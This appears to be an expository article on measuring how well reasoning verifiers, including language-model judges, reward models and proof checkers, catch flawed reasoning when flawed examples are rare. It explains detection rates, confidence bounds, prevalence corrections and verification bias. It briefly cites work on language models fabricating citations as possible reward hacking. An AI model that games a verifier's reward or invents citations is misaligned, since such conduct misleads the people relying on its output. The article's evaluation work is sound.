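# Testing verifiers of reasoning when flawed examples are rare or absent

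## What a reasoning verifier does and what testing it requires

A reasoning verifier is any model, program or procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of reasoning. The reasoning may be a mathematical proof, a worked solution to an exam problem, or the chain of thought that a language model writes before answering. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of many sampled solutions, to filter training data, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards whatever the verifier accepts. Researchers use them to grade benchmarks with more proofs than mathematicians have time to read.

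Anyone who relies on a verifier needs to know how often it catches flawed reasoning and how often it rejects sound reasoning. Mistaken rejections can be measured using sound examples, which are usually plentiful. Measuring how often the verifier catches flaws requires flawed examples, but many natural collections of reasoning contain very few, or none that anyone knows of. This shortage causes most of the difficulty in testing verifiers.

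### Inputs, outputs and kinds of verifier

A verifier takes in a problem and a proposed solution. Some verifiers also need a reference, such as an answer key, a model proof or a suite of software tests. Outputs vary more. *ScalePRM* (2025), a paper on training verifiers without answer keys, specifies three output formats. An outcome model reads the problem and solution and answers yes or no to whether the final answer is correct. A process model marks every step correct or incorrect and then gives an overall verdict. A variant of the process model writes out its rationale before it marks each step. Other verifiers return a number, which becomes a verdict only when someone picks a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more flaws but also rejects more sound work.

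The most demanding format requires the verifier to locate the error and explain why it is an error. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models judge 888 machine-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and compared each verdict and rationale with an expert's analysis. The experts separated fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones, such as slips in notation that a small correction would fix. They also annotated each proof to the end, because the first mistake in a machine-written proof is often trivial and the fatal one comes later.

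The most flexible kind of verifier is the judge, a language model prompted to assess an argument. It can read any prose and needs no preparation beyond the prompt. Process reward models are language models trained to rate individual steps. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), some of them first write a critique of a step and then derive its score from the critique.

Rule-based and formal checkers are ordinary programs. An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a key, a test harness runs the code, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks each inference in a proof written in a fully explicit formal language. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the errors such systems make when they supply training rewards. Answer checkers tend to fail by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" where the key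 has "1/2". On one set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Formal checking is the strongest of these, but its guarantee is narrower than it looks. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean's kernel (the small core program that checks proofs) certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but cannot certify that the statement expresses the intended problem. *Magenta* (2026), a system that moves between informal mathematics and Lean, uses a learned judge to check that match and calls the resulting output "soft" for that reason.

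An acceptance from a judge means even less. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using language models for research in economic theory, points out that when a verifier tries to break a claim and fails, this shows only that the attempts it made didn't work. A flawed lemma would pass if both the proposer and the verifier treated it as true.

### Unsound arguments and wrong answers

Reasoning is unsound, or flawed, if at least one of its steps does not support what is inferred from it, whether or not the final conclusion is true.

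We can prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even by writing the numbers as 2j + 1 and 2k + 1, where j and k are whole numbers, and adding them to get 2(j + k + 1), which is even. Suppose a student instead writes both numbers as 2k + 1. The sum is 4k + 2, or 2(2k + 1), which is also even. The conclusion is true and the algebra is correct, but because the student used one letter for both numbers, the argument proves the claim only when they are equal. It covers 3 + 3 but not 3 + 5.

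A verifier that checks only the conclusion or only recomputes the algebra will pass this proof. A formal checker will also miss the flaw if whoever translated the problem made the same mistake, since the kernel would correctly accept a proof that (2k + 1) + (2k + 1) is even for every k. To catch the flaw, a verifier has to compare the step that introduces the symbols with the claim the proof is supposed to establish.

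Whether accepting the student's proof counts as an error depends on the verifier's job. Gupta and Joshi note that most training set-ups aim only at correct final answers, and by that standard the proof is fine. If the aim is valid reasoning, accepting it is a mistake. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise distinguishes the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from the ability to detect errors in the process, and asks for step-level scores alongside outcome accuracy. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) isolates errors in reasoning with a dataset of solutions that have valid answers but invalid reasoning. It derives four flawed versions from one correctly solved problem, none of which can be distinguished from a correct solution by the final answer. The flaws are missing premises, missing steps, shuffled steps and circular logic, one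 in each version.

Wrong answers are still useful to a tester, because a wrong answer is good evidence of a flaw in the reasoning, unless the answer key is wrong. But solutions with wrong answers are a biased sample, because they contain only flaws that changed the outcome and would never include the student's proof.

### Four outcomes and two rates

A case is either sound or unsound, and the verifier either accepts or rejects it.

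| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning is sound | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| Reasoning is unsound | Miss | Detection |

The detection rate is the share of unsound cases that the verifier rejects, and the miss rate is one minus that. The false-rejection rate is the share of sound cases that it rejects. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so none of them depends on how common flaws are.

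Published figures need translating into these terms because papers differ on which class they call "positive". *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses "false negative" for accepting an invalid proof, while *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, uses "false positive" for accepting an incorrect solution. Both usages are defensible, since the first treats the verifier as looking for flaws and the second treats it as looking for correct work.

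Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, mixes the two rows and does depend on how common flaws are. Suppose 1% of cases are flawed. Out of 1,000 cases, 990 are sound and 10 are not. A verifier that accepts everything is right 990 times and scores 99%, with a detection rate of zero. In general, if p is the prevalence of flaws, D the detection rate and F the false-rejection rate:

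accuracy = p × D + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

When p is small, the term with D in it hardly matters. Two of the models that Kong and colleagues tested illustrate how badly this can mislead. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9% of the invalid proofs and 3.6% of the valid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs and 21.1% of the valid ones. If both kept those rates on data with 1% flawed cases, Opus would score about 96% and GPT-5.5 about 79%. The better detector would come out far behind, and both would lose to the verifier that accepts everything. (The rates would probably not carry over as they stand, since the benchmark deliberately collects proofs that are hard to judge.)

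Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the detection rate with the share of sound cases accepted. A verifier that accepts everything then scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. Youden's J, or D − F, is an equivalent measure. Gupta and Joshi show that when a verifier's errors are random, the learning signal it provides in training shrinks in proportion to J and disappears when J is zero. Balanced accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, though one may do more harm than the other in a given use. It corrects for an uneven sample, but it can't be calculated when there are no flawed cases from which to measure D.

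*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used a judge to decide whether citations written by language models were real or fabricated. The study required in advance that the judge agree with hand-checked labels at least 90% of the time, and on 50 citations it reached 96%. However, only six of the 50 were fabricated, so answering "real" every time would have scored 88%, and the judge's four-citation advantage over that could have been due to chance (p = 0.125). A judge that accepted every real citation and caught only one of the six fabrications would have met the 90% rule. Naboulsi therefore drew a second sample of 150 citations, enriched to include 73 fabrications, and the judge caught 78.1% of them. The study tested citations rather than arguments, and one person did all the labelling.

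### Why flawed cases become scarce

Better generators make fewer mistakes, and the mistakes they still make are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier working without reference answers whose detection rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the solutions got stronger. Flawed examples therefore become scarce at about the time when the verifier most needs testing. How scarce they are depends heavily on the domain. On the doctoral-level problems of Kong and colleagues, the best model in July 2026 scored only 48.9 out of 100 for its proofs, so anyone testing a verifier there would have plenty of flawed proofs.

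Data pipelines remove many of the flaws that do occur. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a common method in which a model produces many solutions, a verifier filters them, and only the accepted ones go back into training. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find similar filtering in records of models using tools and software, where cleaned-up transcripts of successful runs often omit failed actions and retries. A filter that checks only final answers discards the flaws that were easy to label and keeps flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer, such as the student's odd-number proof.

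Curated sources, such as textbook derivations and published proofs, have a similar history. Referees, editors and generations of readers have corrected the errors they noticed, so what remains is mostly sound, and any remaining errors are ones that some careful readers have already missed.

Labelling also takes a lot of expert work. Kong and colleagues needed reviewers with doctoral-level mathematical training, and Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, assigned three to five such experts to each solution and still discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts disagreed. Rare flaws make this worse because, as Collot and colleagues point out, whoever assembles the test set does not know in advance which items are flawed. If 1% of items are flawed, finding 100 flawed items by random sampling requires labelling around 10,000.

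One can choose proofs that are more likely to be flawed, as Kong and colleagues did by sending experts those on which repeated runs of a verifier disagreed. When they collected training data this way, they got so few sound proofs that they had to repair flawed ones to restore the balance. But a flaw that every run missed would have caused no disagreement, so the proof would have been excluded as an easy case.

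### Rare, absent or unrecognised

A tester with too few flawed cases may be in one of three situations, and they call for different remedies.

When flaws are rare in the sample, as in Naboulsi's first 50 citations, a detection rate can be calculated, but from only a handful of cases, so its confidence bounds are wide.

A test sample may contain no flaws at all. In *KG2Cypher*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked a judge against human scores on 200 pairs of questions and database queries. The judge's catch rate, which reflects how often it marked down a pair that people had marked down, was 0.60 for faithfulness and 0.54 for fluency. For completeness, the table shows perfect agreement with the human scores and a pass, but a dash in place of the catch rate. Presumably the human scorers had found no incomplete pairs. If so, the judge passed on completeness without being tested on any incomplete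 pairs, and its catch rate was undefined because it would have been zero divided by zero.

Flaws may also be present but unrecognised, in which case the dataset looks the same as one with no flaws. The detector in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looks for correct answers to science questions that a model reached by an invalid shortcut. According to Naboulsi, it misses 39% of the cases that experts confirmed, so the paper presents its rates as lower bounds. Unrecognised flaws corrupt the labels as well as shrinking the sample. If a dataset lists the student's odd-number proof as sound, a verifier that rejects the proof is marked wrong, and one that accepts it is marked right.

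When natural flaws are scarce, testers can proceed in three ways. They can insert errors into reasoning they believe to be sound. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) altered real transcripts to contain a known inconsistency and tried its scanner on them before using it on natural data. Testers can also construct flaws meant to deceive. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used scientific claims whose most conspicuous part is true and whose error lies elsewhere, and models accepted these more often than ordinary false claims. Finally, testers can defer validation, recording the verifier's verdicts without letting it reject anything until they have enough real flawed cases to test it.

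## What can be inferred from few or no flawed examples

If a test set contains no flawed reasoning, the verifier's detection rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so any estimate must come from another dataset or an assumption. Even a few flawed examples rule out some of these values, though usually fewer than a perfect score suggests.

### What a handful of flaws can show

Suppose a tester has five flawed proofs and the verifier rejects all of them. A verifier that misses a fair share of flaws would sometimes get the same result by luck. If its true miss rate is u and the cases are independent, it has a (1 − u)^5 chance of catching all five. The 95% upper bound is the value of u at which that chance falls to 5%:

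(1 − u)^5 = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

A perfect score on five flaws is therefore compatible with a miss rate of 45%. This figure is an exact one-sided bound. It is exact because it uses the binomial probabilities directly, and one-sided because it limits only how high the miss rate could be. The usual textbook margin of error is useless here because it shrinks to zero whenever the observed rate is 0% or 100%.

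If a verifier catches all m flawed cases, the bound is u = 1 − 0.05^(1/m). Taking logarithms of (1 − u)^m = 0.05 gives m × ln(1 − u) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When u is small, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so u ≈ 3/m. This approximation, called the rule of three, is too pessimistic for very small samples but accurate from about 30 cases upwards.

| Flawed cases, all caught | Exact upper bound on the miss rate | Rule of three |
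|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

If the verifier catches nine of ten flaws instead of all ten, the exact upper bound on its miss rate rises from 26% to 39%.

These figures are valid only if the flawed cases are a random sample of the flaws the verifier will encounter. Ten proofs with the same algebra slip provide closer to one case's worth of evidence than ten, and the formula does not correct for this.

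### When reviewers find no flaws

The rule of three also applies to the prevalence of flaws. If experts review n randomly chosen cases and find no flaws, the prevalence is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 clean reviews, that bound is about 1%, so in a corpus of 100,000 arguments there could still be up to about 1,000 flawed ones. The tester still doesn't know how many of those the verifier would catch.

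Reviewers also miss flaws. If they notice only 60% of them and find none in 300 examples, then 0.6 × p is below 1%, where p is the prevalence of flawed examples, so p could be as high as 1.7%.

### Base rates and the cost of labels

When flaws are rare, most of a verifier's rejections can be wrong even if both of its error rates look respectable. Bayes' rule gives the share of rejections that are right, using the earlier symbols D for the detection rate and F for the false-rejection rate:

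share of rejections that are right = p × D / (p × D + (1 − p) × F)

If 1% of 10,000 cases are flawed, a verifier that detects 90% of flawed cases and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones will reject 90 of the 100 flawed cases and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only about 15% of its 585 rejections are correct. Detecting every flawed case would raise that share to 17%, whereas cutting the false-rejection rate to 1% instead would raise it to 48%.

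A verifier needs a lower false-positive rate when flaws are rarer, or too many of its flags will be wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a language model that flags content for breaking a platform's rules. If 0.1% of the content breaks them, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the model's flags wrong.

The accepted cases look reassuring for the same reason. In the example with 10,000 cases, the verifier accepts 9,415, of which 10 are flawed. This means 99.9% of its acceptances are right, compared with 99% for a verifier that accepts everything. If a tester spot-checks accepted work and finds nearly all of it sound, the tester has mostly learned that flaws are rare.

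Rarity also increases the work a direct test takes. A verifier has to catch 60 flaws out of 60 to bring the upper bound on its miss rate down to 5%. If 0.5% of cases are flawed, finding 60 natural flaws takes about 12,000 random reviews. At half an hour each, that is 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one expert. Testers can reduce this work by targeting the cases most likely to be flawed, or spread it out by waiting for flaws to turn up in ordinary use.

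### Estimating prevalence from the verifier's own verdicts

Since verdicts are cheap and expert labels are not, testers would like to estimate the prevalence of flaws from the flag rate, which is the share of cases the verifier rejects. The raw flag rate won't do, because it includes false rejections and leaves out misses. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few steps. Write S for the specificity, the share of sound cases that the verifier accepts (1 − F). The flag rate is then the sum of correct and false rejections:

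flag rate = p × D + (1 − p) × (1 − S)

flag rate = p × (D + S − 1) + (1 − S)

p = (flag rate + S − 1) / (D + S − 1)

Suppose a verifier flags 2% of cases and has a specificity of 99%. If its detection rate is 90%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.01/0.89, or about 1.1%. If its detection rate is 20%, the prevalence is 0.01/0.19, or about 5.3%. With perfect detection it would be 1.0%, and with a detection rate of 2% it would be 100%. So a tester who doesn't know the detection rate can infer that the prevalence is at least about 1%, but can't set an upper limit on it.

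Even when testers have measured both rates, the estimate can be very imprecise. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, a raw rate of 5.3%. An earlier validation study estimated the test's sensitivity (its detection rate) at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a larger standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and below zero if two had.

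The method often gives negative estimates, which occur whenever the flag rate is lower than the false-rejection rate used in the formula. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, list this as one of the method's two main problems. The other is that the basic formula treats the test's accuracy as known with certainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The judge wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any raw rate below 3.2% gave a negative estimate, which the study replaced with zero. Such a zero means that false matches alone could explain everything the judge flagged, but there may still have been true matches. To address the second problem, the study randomly redrew the judge's two accuracy rates in each of 10,000 simulated repetitions,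 so that its confidence intervals reflected the uncertainty in both.

### How to spend a limited number of labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges and work out how to divide a fixed budget of expert labels between flawed and sound cases. They estimate a model's accuracy, which is one minus the prevalence of flaws, and count correct responses as "positive". In the terms used here, the interval around the estimate is shortest when

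flawed labels / sound labels ≈ (flag rate / acceptance rate) × √(miss rate / false-rejection rate)

The approximation holds when both error rates are small. The tester doesn't know those rates in advance, so the procedure begins with a pilot of, for example, ten flawed and ten sound cases. It adds one success and one failure to each class's count, so that ten out of ten becomes 11/12 instead of 100%, and uses the resulting rates to divide the remaining labels between the two classes. Neither class can end up with fewer labels than it had in the pilot.

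If a verifier flags 2% of cases, misses 10% of flawed ones and wrongly rejects 1% of sound ones, a budget of 200 labels divides into about 12 flawed cases and 188 sound ones. This split makes sense for estimating prevalence because half of the flags are false, so a small error in the false-rejection rate changes the estimate a great deal.

The same split would be a poor way to test the verifier. If it caught all 12 flaws, its miss rate could still be 22%. A tester who wants to know the detection rate should spend most of the budget on flawed cases, if any are available. Lee and colleagues assume that the tester can collect as many cases of each kind as the plan requires, but at 1% prevalence the pilot alone would take about 1,000 random reviews.

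They also ask when a corrected judge is better than ignoring the judge and estimating prevalence from the expert labels alone. If the judge is right with probability q on both sound and flawed cases, and the tester has plenty of labels and unlimited verdicts, the corrected estimate has the lower variance when

p × (1 − p) ≥ q × (1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

For a judge that is right 95% of the time, this holds only if the prevalence is between about 6% and 94%. At 1% prevalence, the judge would have to be right slightly more than 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though one was on an easier benchmark.

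The correction allows the labelled set to contain a much higher proportion of flaws than the natural data, which helps when flaws are rare. This does not bias the result provided that the verifier catches flaws at the same rate in both, which depends on where the extra flaws came from.

### When the denominator is small

The denominator of the correction, D + S − 1, equals D − F, which is Youden's J. When J is zero, the verifier flags sound and flawed cases equally often, so its flags carry no information about prevalence and the formula divides by zero. When J is small but not zero, the estimate is very sensitive to the detection rate. With 2% of cases flagged and a 1% false-rejection rate, a detection rate of 5% implies a prevalence of 25%, and a detection rate of 3% implies 50%. No realistic number of labelled flaws could distinguish those two detection rates.

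Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that errors in the calibration grow in proportion to 1/J and the variance in proportion to 1/J². J can be low in practice. When the judge Mistral Large graded biology answers by Gemma 3, its estimated J was 0.09 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.25), so it may have done no better than chance. On answers by another model, Qwen 2.5, its J was 0.38. Reusing one model's calibration for another can therefore be risky, and one biology comparison that did so ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting J with its interval before relying on any corrected figure.

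Other estimators avoid dividing by J. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's raw rate and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled cases. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimator has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. But it requires labelled data with the same prevalence of flaws as the data under study. Lee and colleagues point out that it becomes biased if the tester adds flawed examples to the labelled set, which a tester with few of them would want to do.

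In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the prevalence and the judge's two rates together, confining each rate to a range that the labelled cases make plausible. This adds some bias but reduces variance, and it helped most when labels were scarce. It can't replace missing flaws, though, because it starts by treating every detection rate as equally likely and narrows the range only as labelled flaws come in. With no labelled flaws, its 75% range for the detection rate would run from 12.5% to 87.5%, based entirely on the starting assumption.

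The Rogan–Gladen correction can produce negative error rates when the labelled sample contains very few flaws. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026), a judge decided whether titles recommended by four language models existed in a catalogue. The hand-labelled film sample contained only three titles that were missing from the catalogue, and the corrected rate of invented film titles was below zero for three of the four models. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result.

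### A gate that flagged nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a verifier whose flag rate was exactly zero. It checked the conduct of a customer-service agent that takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. The verifier assessed whole conversations rather than written arguments, but the statistical problem is the same. A program generated test conversations in which the customer usually spoke five to nine times. A judge then scored each conversation, and an automatic gate passed or failed it.

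In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none. Human reviewers who read the same conversations in full, including the agent's calls to its software tools, confirmed 23 distinct defects and identified seven recurring failure patterns they had not seen in the previous batch. In many of the defects found in the wider study, the agent lost track of something said earlier, such as the contents of the cart or whether the customer had confirmed the order. In one type of scenario, the customer mentions a dairy allergy halfway through and then asks to confirm the order anyway. To handle this properly, the agent has to check the allergy against what is already in the cart.

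The gate caught none of 23 defects, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 13% on its detection rate. Zhang and colleagues also report a detection rate of 0 out of 100 conversations, with an upper bound of 3.7%. This is better read as a bound on the flag rate, since nothing indicates that every conversation contained a defect. In an earlier batch, the gate had caught two of nine recurring patterns (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%).

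The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true defect rate from the gate's output. With a flag rate of zero, the numerator becomes S − 1, which is zero if the gate never fails a good conversation and negative otherwise. The estimated prevalence is therefore zero or less, whatever the reviewers found. If the gate never fails a good conversation and also catches no defects, the numerator and denominator are both zero and the estimate is undefined. A gate can have a flag rate of zero because there are no defects or because it never detects them. The tester could distinguish between these if the detection rate were known. For example, if a gate known to catch 90% of defects flagged none of 100 conversations, the tester could put the prevalence below about 3.3%. Here the evidence about detection came from the human review, which suggested a rate near zero.

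Part of the explanation was that the developers had not connected the judge's output to the gate. The judge scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned no response or broke a hard-coded rule. Zhang and colleagues checked the judge's raw output on 220 conversations, all of which the gate had passed, and found notes about suspected bugs in 125 of them. By a keyword count, 114 notes described problems with order confirmation or the cart, and the judge had scored 113 of those under brand voice because its scoring scheme had no category for them.

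So the 0% measures the gate as deployed and is only weak evidence about the language model inside it. The judge may have noticed many of the defects, but its own detection rate is unknown because it wrote notes on more than half of all conversations, and many of those notes could be false alarms. Testing only the judge's notes would have made the system seem much better than it was. If only the gate had been tested, replacing the model would have seemed like the fix, when the easier first step was to connect its output to the gate.

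The gate would probably catch a larger share of defects in ordinary traffic, because the program that generated the study's conversations was biased towards complicated scenarios of the kind the gate handled worst. The count of 23 comes from a single analyst. When two annotators independently labelled 80 other conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed, so the analyst probably missed some too.

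### Reviewing only what the verifier rejects

In the ordering study, the gate failed no conversations, and the human reviewers read ones it had passed. When reviewers read only rejections, every flaw they find is one the verifier caught, so the measured detection rate is 100% however many flaws it missed. Many teams review only rejections because an expert's time seems most useful there.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Patients who screen positive get a biopsy or other definitive test, but most who screen negative do not. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that leaving out unverified patients makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Researchers often fail to notice the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

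Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a worked example. Of 500 people screened for cancer, 100 have abnormal scans. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 people with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan appears to detect 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But 5 cancers in 40 biopsies suggest about 50 among all 400 people with normal scans, and 50 cancers in 75 biopsies suggest about 67 among all 100 people with abnormal scans. The corrected detection rate is 67/117, or 57%.

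The correction works on average but is fragile, because it depends heavily on the five missed cancers. If doctors had found two missed cancers instead of five, the corrected rate would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correction, with no missed cases in the data. A single missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

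Bias can enter even when reviewers look at every case, if the verifier controls what they see. In Ravikumar's study, the annotator judged whether each recommended title matched an entry in the catalogue. In an early round, the candidate entries came from the matching program the study was testing, so if the program had missed the right entry, the annotator couldn't see it either. On the catalogue where the program made the most mistakes, it therefore appeared to find every title that was really there. Ravikumar discarded those labels and drew the candidates from a separate index.

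To measure how many flaws a verifier misses, testers have to review a large random sample of the cases it accepts. The verifier discussed earlier rejected 585 of 10,000 cases, 90 of them correctly. If experts check all 585 rejections and a random 300 of the 9,415 acceptances, and find no flaws among the 300, the rule of three implies that up to 1% of the accepted cases, or about 94, could be flawed. The detection rate could then be as low as 90/184, or 49%. To show that it is at least 90%, testers would have to rule out more than 10 missed flaws, which by the same rule takes a sample of about 2,800 accepted cases with no flaws. A verifier that caught 90% of flaws would usually fail that test, because a sample of 2,800 would contain three of its missed flaws on average.

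## Searching natural data for flaws that have gone unnoticed

A collection of reasoning may seem flawless only because nobody has checked more than the final answers. Testers should search the data they already have before inserting errors or waiting for new ones to appear.

### Whether the flaws are really absent

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports that hidden flaws are very common in the reasoning of three small open models. The study covers 10,734 traces in which the models answered grade-school maths problems, science questions, and questions that require combining facts from several documents. By its measure, 50% of Mistral 7B's correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55% of Llama 3 8B's and 69% of Qwen 2.5 7B's. In one example, a trace calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gives 12. The answer is correct, but the multiplier should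 be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16.

If these rates were typical, testers would rarely run short of flawed examples. However, the rates come from an automated verifier. Three language models scored each step 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. Advani averaged the scores and counted a trace as flawed if its average was below 0.8. As validation, Advani reports substantial agreement between raters on 500 steps (a kappa of 0.657, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but raters with the same bias would also agree. Advani also sorted 1,000 steps rated as flawed by hand into four types of error, with no category for steps that turned out to be sound.

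Applying a threshold to an average score can also misclassify solutions. One bad step is enough to make reasoning unsound, but an average can hide a bad step in a long solution or exaggerate a small slip in a short one. The student's odd-number proof has one bad step. Written in four steps, it would score 0.75 and count as flawed, but in six steps it would score 0.83 and pass. A two-step solution with one slightly loose step would also score 0.75 and count as flawed.

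The judges flagged 58% of correct answers on average. If they catch 90% of flawed traces and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, the true share of flawed traces is 63% after the Rogan–Gladen correction. If they wrongly flag 40% of sound ones instead, the corrected share is 36%.

Human labels exist for one of the same problem sets, GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems. Zheng and colleagues had experts check 200 GSM8K solutions with correct answers and found flawed steps in seven (3.5%). Advani's rates on GSM8K ranged from 44% to 63%. The two studies used different mixes of models, although two of Advani's three were among Zheng and colleagues' twelve. The experts also discarded solutions they could not agree on, which made up 30% of the total. But even if they discarded 30% of the GSM8K solutions with correct answers and all of those were flawed, the flawed share would rise only to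 about 32%. Many of the GSM8K traces that Advani's judges flagged would therefore probably have passed an expert's review.

Hidden flaws were much more common on harder problems. Among solutions with correct answers, the experts found flawed steps in 18.8% for MATH's competition problems, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Open models from 2024 wrote the solutions, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes on the same problems. But people now give models harder problems, such as the doctoral-level ones used by Kong and colleagues, where flawed proofs are still common. A search for unnoticed flaws is far more likely to succeed on these problems than on grade-school arithmetic.

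### Reviewing a weighted sample

Random review wastes most of an expert's time on sound cases. Targeted review looks harder where flaws are more likely and then corrects for having done so:

1. Divide the cases into groups, called strata, by the verifier's verdict or by a score of how suspicious each case looks.
2. Draw a random sample from every group, taking a larger share of the groups where flaws seem likely.
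3. Have experts label the sampled cases, preferably without seeing the verdicts.
4. Weight each case by the inverse of its group's sampling rate. If experts reviewed one case in ten, each flaw they found counts as ten.

Suppose a verifier rejects 40 of 2,000 cases and accepts the other 1,960. Experts review all 40 rejections and find that 30 are right. They also review 200 of the acceptances and find one flawed case. Each reviewed acceptance represents 1,960/200, or 9.8, acceptances, so the one flawed case counts as 9.8 missed flaws. The estimated detection rate is therefore 30/39.8, or about 75%. Without this weighting, the verifier would seem to have caught 30 of 31 flaws, or 97%.

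The 75% estimate depends on a single missed flaw. It would have been 100% if the experts had found none and 60% if they had found two. The exact 95% interval for one flaw in 200 is 0.013% to 2.75%, which corresponds to between 0.25 and 54 flaws among all the acceptances. The detection rate could therefore be anywhere from roughly 36% to 99%, though it can't exceed 97% because the experts have already found one miss. Reviewing 1,000 acceptances and finding five flaws would give the same estimate with a narrower interval, about 60% to 86%.

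Sorting the acceptances by suspicion helps experts find more flaws, but it can leave a large group almost unexamined. Suppose the experts spend their 200 reviews on the 160 most suspicious acceptances and 40 of the other 1,800. They find five flaws in the suspicious group and none in the other 40. Since the verifier caught 30 flaws, its estimated detection rate is 30/35, or 86%. But 40 clean reviews are compatible with a flaw rate of up to 7.2%, or about 130 flaws among the 1,800. The detection rate could then be as low as 18%. To rule that out, the experts would have to read many more acceptances that don't look suspicious.

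### Active testing

In active testing, a second model, called the surrogate, predicts where the system under test is likely to be wrong. The procedure draws cases to label one at a time, favouring those with the highest predicted error. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, correct for the uneven sampling with an estimator called LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator:

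estimate = (1/M) × Σ v_m × ℓ_m

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1)

N is the number of cases in the pool, and M is the number the tester can label. For the m-th case drawn, ℓ_m is the loss, which could be 1 if the verifier was wrong and 0 if it was right, and q_m is the procedure's probability of picking that case. If all the remaining cases are equally likely to be picked, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1), every weight is 1, and the estimate is a plain average. Otherwise, a case gets a weight below 1 if its q_m was higher than 1/(N − m + 1), and above 1 if it was lower.

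With 200 labels available for the same 1,960 acceptances, the first case drawn has a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, and 4.6 if it was a fifth as likely. If it is the only flaw found, the estimated number of missed flaws is about 3 with the smaller weight and about 45 with the larger one.

If each miss counts as a loss of 1, the estimate is the share of cases that are missed flaws. To calculate the detection rate, the tester also needs the number of flaws the verifier caught, which they get here by reviewing the 40 rejections.

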